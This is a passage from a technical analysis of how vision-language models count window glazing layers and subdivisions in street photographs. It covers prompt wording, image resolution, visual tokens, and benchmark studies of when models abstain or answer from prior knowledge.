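These were small, text-only models from 2024, and larger ones may follow definitions more faithfully. The finding still matters for the pane question because the Swedish field had the word "pane" in its name. If an analyst added a perfect definition of glazing layers but kept the name, the model would have a definition that points to layers and a name that also suggests subdivisions.

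### A rewrite of the pane question

A safer version avoids the word "pane" altogether and asks for both quantities:

> For both fields, describe the most common type of window on the façade. One window is everything inside one opening in the wall.
>
> glazing_layers: The number of sheets of glass lying one behind another. Imagine a straight line from outside to inside through the middle of one area of glass, and count the sheets it crosses. Do not count areas lying side by side. A single-glazed window with six areas of glass has 1 layer, not 6. [1, 2, 3, 4, not visible]
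>
> subdivisions: The number of areas of glass lying side by side, with glazing bars or parts of the frame between them. Do not count sheets lying one behind another. A triple-glazed window without bars has 1 subdivision, not 3. [1-, not visible]

For a double-glazed window with six areas of glass, the right answers are now 2 and 6. The imaginary line rules out an answer of 12, the number of separate sheets, and the sentence about openings defines what counts as one window. Each counter-example describes the mistake that the field makes likely and uses a window for which the two counts differ.

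The second field in the rewrite helps even if the analyst cares only about insulation, because it gives the model a separate place to report the number of subdivisions, which is often the easiest thing to count in the picture. The rewrite also drops the average. If half the windows on a façade have two subdivisions and half have six, the average is four, but no window has four.

The closed list of answers for layers excludes a 6, but the model can still count subdivisions and answer 2, 3 or 4. Those substitutions would be the hardest to spot anyway. The "not visible" option lets the model abstain, although it may not use it. No definition helps if the photograph doesn't show the second sheet of glass.

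The new wording may also cause new errors. Pita describes a case in which a language model sorted a fixed set of comments by the moral concerns they expressed. The model found appeals to authority 96% more often than people did when the prompt had no worked examples, and 38% less often when it had them. Both counter-examples in the rewritten pane question have a correct count of 1, so they might likewise push answers towards 1. An analyst should therefore test the rewritten question afresh.

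### A counting rule on 114 façades

Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa's rule about panes shows how much a short definition can leave unsettled. They asked three vision-language models to count the windows, doors and balconies in 114 photographs of building façades, leaving out shop windows at street level. Software had straightened the photographs to look as if the camera faced the wall directly. For comparison, they used two programs, SAM 3 and Grounding DINO, that mark every object of a named kind in an image.

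| Method | Average error in the number of windows per façade |
|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.7 |
| Always answering 29 | 19.4 |

SAM 3's lead over Claude and Gemini was too small to show that it was better. A few large buildings account for much of the error. On the 13 façades with more than 60 windows, every method was off by an average of at least 40 windows per façade, so these buildings account for at least 520 of Claude's total error of roughly 1,145 windows.

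Some of the remaining error may come from the reference counts rather than from miscounting. A program produced these counts from maps that mark which parts of each façade are window, door or balcony, and it counted each connected patch as one object. Two windows that touch on the map could therefore count as one, and a window split into several pieces could count as several. Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa warn that the wording of their prompt is "not guaranteed to match every connected-region reference". A model that followed the prompt perfectly could still be marked wrong because the reference counts correspond to a slightly different question.

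Their results do not separate these mismatches from real miscounts. They also do not show whether the rule about panes helped, since every model received it. Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa compared two wordings in an experiment on roofs, but not in one on windows.

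## How distance and image scale change what the model can see

However well a question about glazing layers is worded, the model needs a photograph that shows them. The layers are harder to see than the grid of subdivisions because they are transparent and only a centimetre or two apart, while the grid is often more than a metre wide.

### The cues for layers and for subdivisions

Double glazing has two sheets of glass held apart by a spacer, a strip around the edge. *Window selection balancing act*, from New Zealand's building research organisation, BRANZ, lists standard sealed units with 4 mm glass and air gaps of 8 or 12 mm, and wider gaps of 12 or 16 mm.

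Someone standing at the window can count the layers of glass with a light. The US Department of Energy's *Window Improvement Decision Tree* (2023) suggests holding a penlight or a phone's flashlight up to a double-glazed window and looking for four reflections. Each sheet of glass reflects light from both its front and back surfaces, so three sheets should give six reflections. BRANZ describes the same test with a flame, done from inside the building. Both guides present the test mainly as a way to find a heat-reflecting coating, which gives one of the reflections a different colour.

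A street camera has no flashlight at the glass. It depends on reflections of the sky, trees and other buildings, and geometry works against it. Suppose two flat, parallel sheets lie a distance g apart. The camera is at distance d from the wall, the reflected object is at distance D from it, and φ is the angle between the line of sight and the perpendicular to the wall. On the wall, the two reflections of the object are then about

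2g tan φ × d/(d + D)

apart. The separation is largest when the object is close to the glass, which is why the flashlight works. It is zero when the camera looks straight at the window. The Swedish pipeline kept only sightlines almost perpendicular to the wall, so windows near the middle of the picture would show almost no separation. At the edge of a 20-metre façade seen from 20 metres, tan φ is 0.5. With g = 15 mm and a tree 20 metres from the wall, the two reflections of the tree are 7.5 mm apart.

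Real glass is rarely so flat. The sheets of a sealed unit bend slightly when temperature and air pressure change, so the two reflections can have different shapes and lie much farther apart than the formula predicts. The models in the early Swedish tests may have identified layers this way, although Johansson and colleagues do not describe the reflections. The cue is unreliable because it is only available when the glass reflects something with a clear outline.

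The spacer is a second cue, but it is narrow, the frame partly hides it, and it is easiest to see from an angle. Glazing bars are much easier to photograph because they lie across the face of the window, so a camera directly facing the wall captures their full width.

### How much wall one pixel covers

A short calculation shows when each cue is large enough to appear in the picture. Suppose the camera points straight at a flat wall from distance d, with a horizontal field of view θ. The line to the centre of the picture and the line to its edge form a right-angled triangle with the wall, and the angle at the camera is θ/2. Half of the visible wall is therefore d tan(θ/2) wide, and all of it is 2d tan(θ/2). If the image is W pixels wide, one pixel covers a width of

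p = 2d tan(θ/2) / W.

Google's Street View Static API, which serves single images, returns at most 640 by 640 pixels (Google, *Street View Static API Usage and Billing*). The field of view is 90° by default and can be up to 120°, and a smaller angle zooms in further (Google, *Streetview request and response*). The published steps of the Swedish pipeline list the camera's direction, tilt and zoom but no image size, so this example assumes the maximum, W = 640.

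From 10 metres away, a 90° field of view spans 20 metres of wall, so each pixel in a 640-pixel-wide image covers about 3.1 cm. If a 6-metre façade fills the frame instead, each pixel covers about 0.9 cm.

| Feature | Size | Pixels, 20 m façade | Pixels, 6 m façade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole window | 1.2 m | 38 | 128 |
| One of two subdivisions side by side | 0.6 m | 19 | 64 |
| Glazing bar | 3 cm | 1.0 | 3.2 |
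| Gap between layers | 15 mm | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The bar's width is an assumption, and many bars are thinner. The figures for the gap are on the high side because the gap extends away from the camera and appears at its full width only from a steep angle.

Two reflections look separate only if there is a pixel of different brightness between them, so they need to be about two pixels apart. A shift of 15 mm is too small for that on either façade. A glazing bar one pixel wide is still visible because it is long. A bar 1.5 metres high crosses 48 rows of pixels on the larger façade, usually in a colour that contrasts with the dark glass. Even a bar half a pixel wide would leave a faint line. The same photograph can therefore show the grid of bars clearly but contain no usable trace of the second sheet of glass.

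### Why distance is a poor measure in the Swedish pipeline

With a fixed field of view, the width of wall that each pixel covers is proportional to distance. At 90°, a pixel covers 1.6 cm of wall from 5 metres and 14 cm from 45 metres. But the Swedish program adjusted the zoom to fit the façade to the frame. When the façade exactly fills the picture, 2d tan(θ/2) equals the width of the wall, B, so distance cancels out and the formula becomes p = B/W. A 20-metre façade gives 3.1 cm per pixel both from 10 metres with a 90° field of view and from 45 metres with a field of view of about 25°.

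However, zooming in beyond the original photograph's resolution adds pixels but no detail. Street View panoramas are at most 13,312 pixels wide for the full 360°, according to Google's *Street View Tiles*. At a distance d from the camera, each pixel covers a width of at least 2πd/13,312, which is about 0.9 cm at 20 metres and 2.4 cm at 50 metres.

The finest real detail is therefore the larger of the two figures, B/W and 2πd/13,312.

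| Façade width | Distance | Wall per pixel in the image | Wall per pixel in the panorama | Finest real detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 20 m | 3.1 cm | 0.9 cm | 3.1 cm |
| 20 m | 50 m | 3.1 cm | 2.4 cm | 3.1 cm |
| 6 m | 20 m | 0.9 cm | 0.9 cm | 0.9 cm |
| 6 m | 50 m | 0.9 cm | 2.4 cm | 2.4 cm |

Camera distance and façade width limit detail equally when the camera is about 3.3 times as far away as the façade is wide. Since the pipeline allowed a camera distance of at most 50 metres, distance could reduce the detail only for façades narrower than about 15 metres. For wider façades, such as a wide block of flats, the width determined the level of detail.

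This calculation leaves out blur, haze, image compression and lower-resolution panoramas, all of which could make distance matter more. It doesn't refute Johansson and colleagues' explanation for the change in the window counts. If someone chose the early test images by hand, or used a fixed zoom, the full run may well have had coarser pictures. But the early images might also have shown smaller buildings. To test the explanation, an analyst should record the distance and the finest real detail for each image.

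### From the image to visual tokens

The model may not receive the image at the size the analyst sent. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) compares the image-size rules of four vendors. Recent Claude models shrink an image until its long side is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits into 4,784 visual tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Gemini by default turns any image into at most 1,120 tokens. OpenAI's default keeps the full size but rejects an image that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and another setting shrinks larger images to 2,500 patches.

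A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is shrunk to 2,212 by 1,659 before it reaches Claude, so every detail in it loses almost half its width. A Street View image of 640 by 640 pixels is small enough to keep its full size, since it needs only 400 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Vohra and Xu did not test GPT-4o, the model in the Swedish study, so their rules don't show what happened to the Swedish images.

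Even if the image isn't shrunk, each patch is large compared with a window. In the picture of the 20-metre façade, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers a square metre of wall, so one token may have to represent most of a window, including its bars and any trace of a second sheet. A token can hold a lot of information about its patch, but training determines which details it preserves.

### An eye exam for models

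Vohra and Xu measured how small a detail can be before models miss it. They tested two models each from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, and one open model, Qwen3.8-27B. Each test image had a random five-character code on a plain grey background, with a red ring around the code to make it easy to find. The capital letters were between 4 and 128 pixels high, and the backgrounds ranged from 1,024 by 768 to 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. The "readable size" is the letter height at which a model reads half of the codes without error.

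On the smallest background, every model had a readable size of 6 pixels or less. Between the smallest and largest backgrounds, the readable size rose from 4.2 to 12.0 pixels for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 4.2 to 13.2 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Image shrinking explains most of this rise for Claude. Vohra and Xu also applied the stricter image size limit of older Claude models, which reduces the pixels per side by a factor of 1.74. This increased the readable size on the largest background by a factor of 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the next largest background, the factor was about 1.55.

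A capital letter 5 pixels high has strokes about one pixel wide. Current models can therefore use details as fine as the glazing bars on the 20-metre façade, at least when the contrast is as strong as black print on white. Nothing in the eye exam suggests they could detect a half-pixel gap.

### Small objects in real photographs

Reading a code is easier than answering a question about a small object in a busy scene. Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs, and added an option to each for when the image did not show enough detail to tell. They sent every photograph in three ways: whole, as an overview with up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original file, and through a two-step zoom, in which the model named the region it needed and then received that region with an overview.

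| Model | Whole photo | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

The gains for the two OpenAI models are overstated because the default setting rejected 215 of the photographs, and each rejection counted as a wrong answer. On the photographs that the default setting accepted, Sol scored 79.0% without tiles. The two-step zoom used about 40% as many image tokens as the tiles.

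The result most relevant to the Swedish images is that tiles raised accuracy even on the 304 questions for which Claude received the photo at full size, by 12.2 percentage points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think this is because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photo. They also tried zooming only when a detail 16 pixels high would become unreadable, but this missed most of the gain for Claude and Gemini. In the one set of photographs with marked objects, the median object was 36 pixels across, about as wide as the window on the 20-metre façade, and tiles still improved accuracy by 8 to 18 points. The pixel counts above are therefore minimums, and meeting them doesn't guarantee a right answer.

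Vohra and Xu then looked at the questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but incorrectly with the whole photo, where the whole photo had probably lost the detail. Claude and Gemini both chose the "cannot tell" option in 49% to 57% of these cases, but Gemini gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in 43% to 48% of them, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude. Some of these cases are due to chance, since 8 to 37 answers per model changed in the other direction, from right with the whole photo to wrong with tiles.

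In the eye exam, by contrast, models rarely gave a reading for a code that was far too small to read. Vohra and Xu suggest that the format explains much of the difference, because a code has to be exactly right, whereas multiple choice always offers a plausible guess. A question about the number of panes is closer to multiple choice, because 2 is a plausible answer for almost any window.

### Object size and search load

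A large image can cause trouble in a second way. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, separate the size of an object from the amount of work in one request. They measure object size in visual tokens:

S = ms/t,

where m is the side of the object in pixels of the original image, s is the factor by which the image shrinks or grows before the model receives it, and t is the side of a token in pixels. With 32-pixel tokens and no resizing, the window on the 20-metre façade has S = 1.2. A square subdivision half as wide as the window has S = 0.6, and the gap between the layers has about 0.015. The other quantity, L, is the search load, meaning everything that the model must search and report in one request. The number of target objects is a rough measure of it.

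Shi and colleagues sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models, using 3,398 images. Most of the images were artificial, and the rest were architectural drawings, floor plans and natural photographs. The researchers gave the model an example of an object, and it had to give the position of every other instance. The main measure was recall, the share of those instances that the model found.

Users can raise Gemini 3.8's token budget while the pixels stay the same, which made it possible to change S on its own. Across three budgets, the model's recall for objects 8 pixels wide rose from 0.44 to 0.54 to 0.71. The value of S at which a model found half of the objects ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28.

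Search load had a separate effect. At a fixed S, the open model Qwen3-VL found both objects in pictures with two, but only 22% in pictures with 96. When Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles of a drawing into one picture at the same scale, recall for GPT-5.6 fell from 0.77 to 0.47, even though the typical packed picture contained only four targets.

The Swedish prompt probably placed a heavy load on the model, because it asked for an average over all the windows in view and for 34 other features of the building. Nobody has measured how much this affected the pane field.

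The S a model needs depends on the image size and the model. Vohra and Xu found that Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters 0.06 of a token high on their largest background but needed 0.15 on their smallest, so a token on a large image evidently carried more detail. Newer models also need a smaller S. To reach 0.9 in both recall and precision (the share of reported positions that were correct), Gemini 3.8 needed S = 0.76 and Gemini 4 needed 0.29. GPT-4o is older than any of the models in either study, so it may well have needed larger objects.

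### Some properties survive at a smaller scale

Windows are a special case because their grid and layers belong to the same object but become unreadable at different scales. Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) found something similar with simple shapes in *CIVET*. Each scene showed one shape in one cell of a nine-by-nine grid. They used every combination of four shapes, six colours and three finishes in every cell, which gave 5,832 scenes. They drew the scenes at 336, 672 and 1,344 pixels per side, and repeated them with objects half the width and height.

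At 336 pixels, the four vision-language models were 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate on shape when the objects were smaller, but no more than 2 points less accurate on colour. At 672 pixels, accuracy on shape fell by 0 to 6 points. So a model could still report the colour of an object whose shape had become harder to recognise.

The effect was much larger for cut-out photographs of a zebra, a giraffe and an elephant. At 672 pixels, the models' accuracy was 28 to 50 percentage points lower on the smaller animals than on the regular-sized ones. Larger images helped Qwen2-VL most. It processes images without resizing them, and its accuracy on the regular-sized animals rose from 60% to 86% and then 97% as the images grew. These were small models from 2024, with at most 13 billion parameters. Rizzoli and colleagues also note that two object sizes are too few to establish how accuracy depends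 on size.

### From lost accuracy to a different question

All three studies measure how often models get the intended question wrong, but none could have detected a model answering a different question. CIVET supplied a list of permitted answers with each question, so a model asked for a shape could hardly reply with a colour. The options in *Know When to Zoom* also all belonged to the question asked, and Shi and colleagues asked only for the positions of objects.

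When the cue for layers disappears, a model can abstain, answer 2 because double glazing is common, or count the subdivisions instead. Only the last would be task substitution. Lost detail explains why answers about layers should get worse, but it does not predict which of these responses a model will give.

If scale causes the switch, the model should count a window's layers in a sharp picture and the same window's subdivisions in a coarse one. The many answers of 6 in the Swedish data do not show that the model would have counted layers in sharper pictures.

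### When cropping and zooming help

Whether a closer view helps depends on where the detail was lost. If the service shrank the photograph, a crop from the original file restores it. If the analyst requested a small image from a detailed panorama, requesting a narrower field of view also restores it. But if the camera never recorded the detail, no processing can recover it. Similarly, Shi and colleagues prove that enlarging the image the model would receive anyway, or drawing a grid over it, adds no information about the objects in it. Enlargement can still raise accuracy, because each object then covers more tokens and the model can make better use of the information already there.

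For the 20-metre façade seen from 20 metres, the panorama has about 3.3 times finer detail than the single 640-pixel image. An analyst could request four views, each covering 6 metres of wall, so that each window would be 128 pixels wide instead of 38 and its bars would be easy to see. A 15 mm gap between reflections would grow from 0.5 to 1.6 pixels, still short of the two needed to separate them. From 50 metres, the same gap could never span more than about 0.6 pixels of real detail. The camera would have to be within about 16 metres for a 15 mm gap to span two pixels, and the reflections would have to actually be that 15 mm apart.

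Shi and colleagues give two conditions for splitting an image safely. No view should show the objects at a smaller scale than the whole image did, and neighbouring views should overlap by at least the size of one object. In their data, a two-by-two split without overlap cut through 9% to 19% of the objects. On a façade, a cut through a window could change how many subdivisions the model counts in it. Four views, each 6 metres wide and overlapping the next by 1.2 metres, are just enough to cover a 20-metre wall.

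Applying the rule to five models on two sets of drawings raised recall significantly in five of the ten combinations. Gemini 3.8 improved from 0.62 to 0.90 on one set, while GPT-6.1 had little room to improve at 0.97. The rule used 3.1 to 8.6 times as many tokens as sending the whole image. It is also based on the assumption that more tokens per object do no harm, which isn't always true. GPT-5.6's F1 score on full drawings was 0.89 when the long side was 1,600 pixels, but fell to 0.33 in high-resolution mode.

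To save tokens, an analyst could zoom only when the first reply expresses uncertainty. In Vohra and Xu's tests, this worked well for Claude, coming within 1.4 points of always using tiles while needing 62% to 70% of the image tokens. It is less promising for catching task substitution, because a model that detects six clear areas of glass may answer 6 without expressing uncertainty.

When the layers are invisible, zooming in could even make the substitution more likely, because a closer crop shows the bars more clearly but doesn't reveal the second sheet. The correct answer to a question about layers is then "not visible". Finding the actual number requires a closer photograph taken from an angle, or someone checking at the window with a flashlight.

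## Why the model gives an answer when the evidence is missing

A photograph of the double-glazed window with six subdivisions may show no trace of the second sheet of glass. A model asked how many layers of glazing the window has can then abstain, count something visible, such as the 6 subdivisions, or answer 2 from prior knowledge, meaning what it learned in training about windows in general.

The reply 2 happens to be right for this window, but the model answered "how many layers do windows like this usually have?" instead of measuring this one. It would probably give the same reply for a single-glazed window that looked the same from the street. Over many images, answering from prior knowledge can therefore be task substitution, just as counting subdivisions can.

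### Why guessing pays

Many tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so it pays to guess however small p is. If a wrong answer costs c points, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining only when

p > c/(1 + c).

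A penalty of one point puts the threshold at 0.5, and a penalty of three points puts it at 0.75.

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), citing a *Nature* paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, attributes unsupported answers to standard training and evaluation, which it says reward answering even when the evidence is weak. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) offers a similar hypothesis about the stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions and give replies people like. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by changing the rewards in ordinary training.

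A required numeric field can also make a model answer when it would otherwise abstain. Suppose that, without this constraint, a model would abstain with probability 0.6, reply 6 with probability 0.3 and reply 2 with probability 0.1. If software allows only numbers, it rules out the abstention and scales up the other probabilities in proportion. The probability of a number n becomes p(n)/(1 − p(abstain)), which is 0.75 for 6 and 0.25 for 2. The analyst probably receives a 6, even though the model's most likely reply was an abstention. A prompt that demands a number also makes a numeric answer more likely, even without software that enforces it. The Swedish prompt did this by asking for a minimal value when evidence was lacking.

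### Missing evidence and damaged evidence

Models seldom abstain even when the format allows it. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 questions, 942 of them unanswerable. They started with answerable questions from two existing collections, one with exam-style questions about images in science, medicine and engineering, and the other with questions about long documents. They made some of these unanswerable using 22 kinds of change, such as covering at least 70% of an image with black rectangles, making it 15 times darker, hiding pages of a document, or rewriting the question to ask about something the image didn't contain.

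Two models checked every altered question, and the researchers rejected those that both could still answer. Human annotators reviewed a sample and confirmed 98% of the questions labelled unanswerable.

The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that spelled out consequences for wrong answers.

| Model | Exam questions, ordinary prompt | Exam questions, warning | Documents, ordinary prompt | Documents, warning |
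|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 17.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 2.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 37.9% |

The warning lowered accuracy on the answerable questions only slightly, by at most 6.5 percentage points. Since changing the prompt had such a large effect on the unanswerable ones, the models must often have had some usable sign that evidence was missing, even though it didn't affect their replies to the ordinary prompt.

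How often a model abstained also depended on what was wrong. Madhusudhan and colleagues broke down the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the warning and step-by-step reasoning.

| Source | What was wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Question rewritten to ask for unavailable information | 78.5% |
| Exam questions | Several defensible answers | 45.8% |
| Exam questions | Image darkened, blurred or partly blocked | 43.3% |
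| Exam questions | Parts of the image masked or cropped away | 26.2% |
| Documents | Evidence removed | 86.4% |
| Documents | Evidence corrupted | 71.4% |
| Documents | Question outside the document's scope | 64.8% |
| Documents | Contradictory caption added | 37.6% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to answer anyway when it is degraded or contradictory. The masked images don't fully fit this conclusion, because masking removes evidence yet led to the fewest abstentions. Their fuller explanation is that abstention depends on how obvious the missing evidence is. A missing page is easy to notice, whereas a partly masked diagram still leaves fragments to reason from. The exam categories have only 48 to 80 questions each, so the order of the two middle ones means little, but the difference between 78.5% and 26.2% is too large to be chance.

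A distant window belongs with the degraded evidence, since only its finest detail is missing. It may be an even harder case than those in the benchmark, because a street photograph that is slightly too coarse looks normal, whereas a black rectangle or a heavy blur is obvious. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its confidence from 1 to 5, treating every rating of 4 or less as an abstention caught 96.4% of the questions about heavily blurred figures in documents.

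### Unanswerable questions about ordinary photographs

The VAD-R benchmark, by He and Chen, avoids visible damage by using unedited photographs. Half of its 1,852 questions cannot be answered from the photograph. A language model wrote the candidate questions, and He and Chen discarded any that a small classifier could correctly label as answerable or unanswerable from the wording alone. Similar giveaways are a problem in older benchmarks. In part of one, a classifier that saw only the image was over 99% accurate, because the benchmark's makers had created unanswerable questions by blanking out table cells.

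He and Chen asked eight open and three closed models to answer questions. In a separate test, they asked the models to judge, yes or no, whether each question was answerable.

| Measure | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions caught, answering directly | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| Unanswerable questions caught, asked to judge | 78.0% | 94.9% |
| Answerable questions accepted, answering directly | 100.0% | 98.0% |
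| Answerable questions accepted, asked to judge | 77.2% | 68.4% |

Asking for a judgement helped greatly, but it also made the models reject roughly a quarter to a third of the valid questions.

To see whether information about missing evidence was present during direct answering, He and Chen examined the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. They calculated the average state at the last token of the prompt for answerable questions and for unanswerable ones. The direction from one average to the other gives a scale for scoring any new question.

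They built this scale from prompts that asked for a judgement, then applied it to the hidden states from direct answering. In a late layer, a randomly chosen answerable question scored higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 90% of the time. So the model's hidden states just before the reply contained a good deal of information about whether the question was answerable, but the reply rarely reflected it.

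He and Chen used correct labels to find the pattern, and the model may not use that pattern when it produces a reply, so it would be too strong to conclude that the model "knows" it should abstain. Their training experiment is stronger evidence of what models can learn to do. They trained the model to choose between answering and abstaining before writing anything else. The share of questions on which it chose correctly rose from 56.7% to 86.3%, and from 59.3% to 88.7% for a larger version. Always answering would score 50%.

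### When another quantity is in plain view

The evidence closest to the window problem comes from *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of spatial questions. The researchers used computer-generated rooms, so they knew the true size and position of every object. In some pictures, one object partly or completely blocked another. In others, the camera moved towards one of two similar objects, which made their relative sizes misleading. The model could always choose "Cannot determine".

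For the blocked objects, the table gives the precision and recall of each model's abstentions. Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. The last two columns describe the replies to the misleading size questions.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Size: followed appearance | Size: abstained |
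|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 63.6% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.9% | 8.4% | 63.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 21.1% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7% | 49.4% | 57.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.8% | 51.4% | 68.4% | 6.2% |

Of the questions about blocked objects, 22% were unanswerable, so abstaining at random would give a precision of 22%. All the models had higher precision than that, but none combined high precision with high recall. GPT-4o, the model in the Swedish study, abstained readily when it had the option, but more than half of its abstentions were on answerable questions.

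The models made an error very like the Swedish one on the size questions. They were supposed to compare the objects' physical sizes, but most of their replies instead fitted the sizes on the page, which the picture shows more directly. Perspective can sometimes provide clues to physical size, so abstaining was not the only acceptable reply.

The visible alternative seems to matter a great deal. On a sample of the misleading size questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained 6.7% of the time with the picture and 79.3% of the time without it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the list of possible answers but kept the picture, the share of replies that followed appearance fell only from 53.4% to 51.0%, so the multiple-choice format wasn't responsible. Glazing bars may have the same effect on a question about layers, by supplying an obvious number to report.

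From the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhang and colleagues could easily read off which object looked larger, but could predict which one really was larger only slightly better than chance. Unlike in VAD-R, the model had apparently not extracted the needed information. Either failure could occur with a distant window, and nobody has examined which one does.

### Answers from prior knowledge

In one example from the Swedish data, GPT-4o reported that Turning Torso, a tower in Malmö, has 54 floors, which matches the register. The model probably didn't count them. Johansson and colleagues note that it had correctly identified the tower, which online texts describe in detail. It may have used the photograph only to identify the building and taken the number of floors from prior knowledge.

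The model also answered 54 for two other buildings, which the register lists with 3 and 7 floors. Both had been demolished before the photographs were taken, and the 54-floor tower was visible behind where they had stood. Both cases also passed the visibility check, so an abstention rule based on the model's own assessment of the picture had failed.

Less famous buildings show subtler signs of guesswork. According to the energy certificates, 15,597 of the buildings date from the 1940s and 13,629 from the 1990s, but the model assigned only 77 and 626 to those decades. Johansson and colleagues suspect that it was guessing from general knowledge that less is built during wars and economic crises. The model also seems to have estimated the number of floors rather than counted them. It never answered 11 or 13, although 463 certificates record one of those numbers, and its most common answer for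 these buildings was 10.

In most photographs, a model can recall the usual number of something or count what is there and get the same answer. To tell which it is doing, researchers alter pictures to contradict common knowledge. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a leg to animals, changed familiar logos and flags, and removed pieces from chessboards, among other changes. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched what is normally true. Asking the models to double-check barely improved their accuracy.

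Removing the background raised accuracy to 38%, which suggests that the familiar setting had encouraged the usual answer. Vo and colleagues also found that the picture itself can create an expectation. In grids where one cell broke the pattern, 43% of the models' counts for that cell matched the number expected from the neighbouring cells. Windows on a façade often form a similar grid, so a model may easily misreport one replaced window among many old ones.

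Newer models still have the problem. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, mostly with small counts so that difficulty with counting was less likely to explain the errors. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. In 77% of their errors, the models gave the usual count. They gave the usual count far more often when a part was missing (64–67% of the time) than when there was an extra one (22–36%).

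Warning the models that some pictures had unusual counts raised accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points. Most tests ran with reasoning off, but turning it on in four open models added just 3.8 points.

The effect depends heavily on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the usual answer to 84.5% of the counting questions about altered images, but was right on 85.1% of the altered industrial images. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models returned the usual count for 73% of altered insects and other bugs but only 9% of altered pictures in the housing category. Models may therefore be less prone to this error when counting windows or subdivisions, which vary from house to house, than when counting glazing layers, where a few values cover almost every window.

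In these experiments, the evidence against the usual answer was clearly visible. A photograph that doesn't show the layers contains no such evidence, so prior knowledge should influence the answer at least as much. The usual answer may well be right more often than in the experiments, since most real windows are normal. But an energy survey needs to find the buildings for which it is wrong.

### Ways to make a model abstain

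Some methods change the model itself. Hasanov and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They identified some features that were more active when the open model LLaVA-1.6 correctly abstained and others that were more active when it correctly answered. While the model processed a prompt, they strengthened the abstention features and weakened the answering features.

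On UNK-VQA, a benchmark that includes deliberately unanswerable questions about images, this steering raised the model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. With a prompt encouraging abstention, the model abstained on 93.8% of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 6.1% of the answerable ones.

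Steering looks less promising for windows than these figures suggest. Hasanov and colleagues found that the features mainly picked up mismatches, such as a question that did not fit the picture, but a question about panes does fit a photograph of windows. When the question and picture fitted but the right option was missing from the list, steering did worse than rejecting answers with a low probability.

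Training can more directly teach a model to abstain instead of answering a different question. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their spatial questions, the share of size answers that followed appearance fell from 58.6% to zero on new scenes. Most of these became abstentions, which rose to 86.2%, while correct answers reached only 13.8%. That result might still suit an analyst who wants to know which photographs are unusable.

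Most analysts can change only the prompt. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to consider what evidence was present and what was missing before replying, its abstention rate on MM-AQA's unanswerable exam questions rose from 1.2% to 62.8%, with no loss of accuracy on the answerable ones. But the same instruction reduced its accuracy on answerable document questions from 67.3% to 46.4%.

### What a "cannot tell" option can repair

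If a numeric field also accepts "not visible", the format no longer forces the model to give a number. The model may still not use this option, as GPT-5-mini's recall of 8.4% shows. Asking about visibility first, in a separate request, is probably better. The question should name the needed detail, for example "Does this photograph show how many sheets of glass lie one behind another?"

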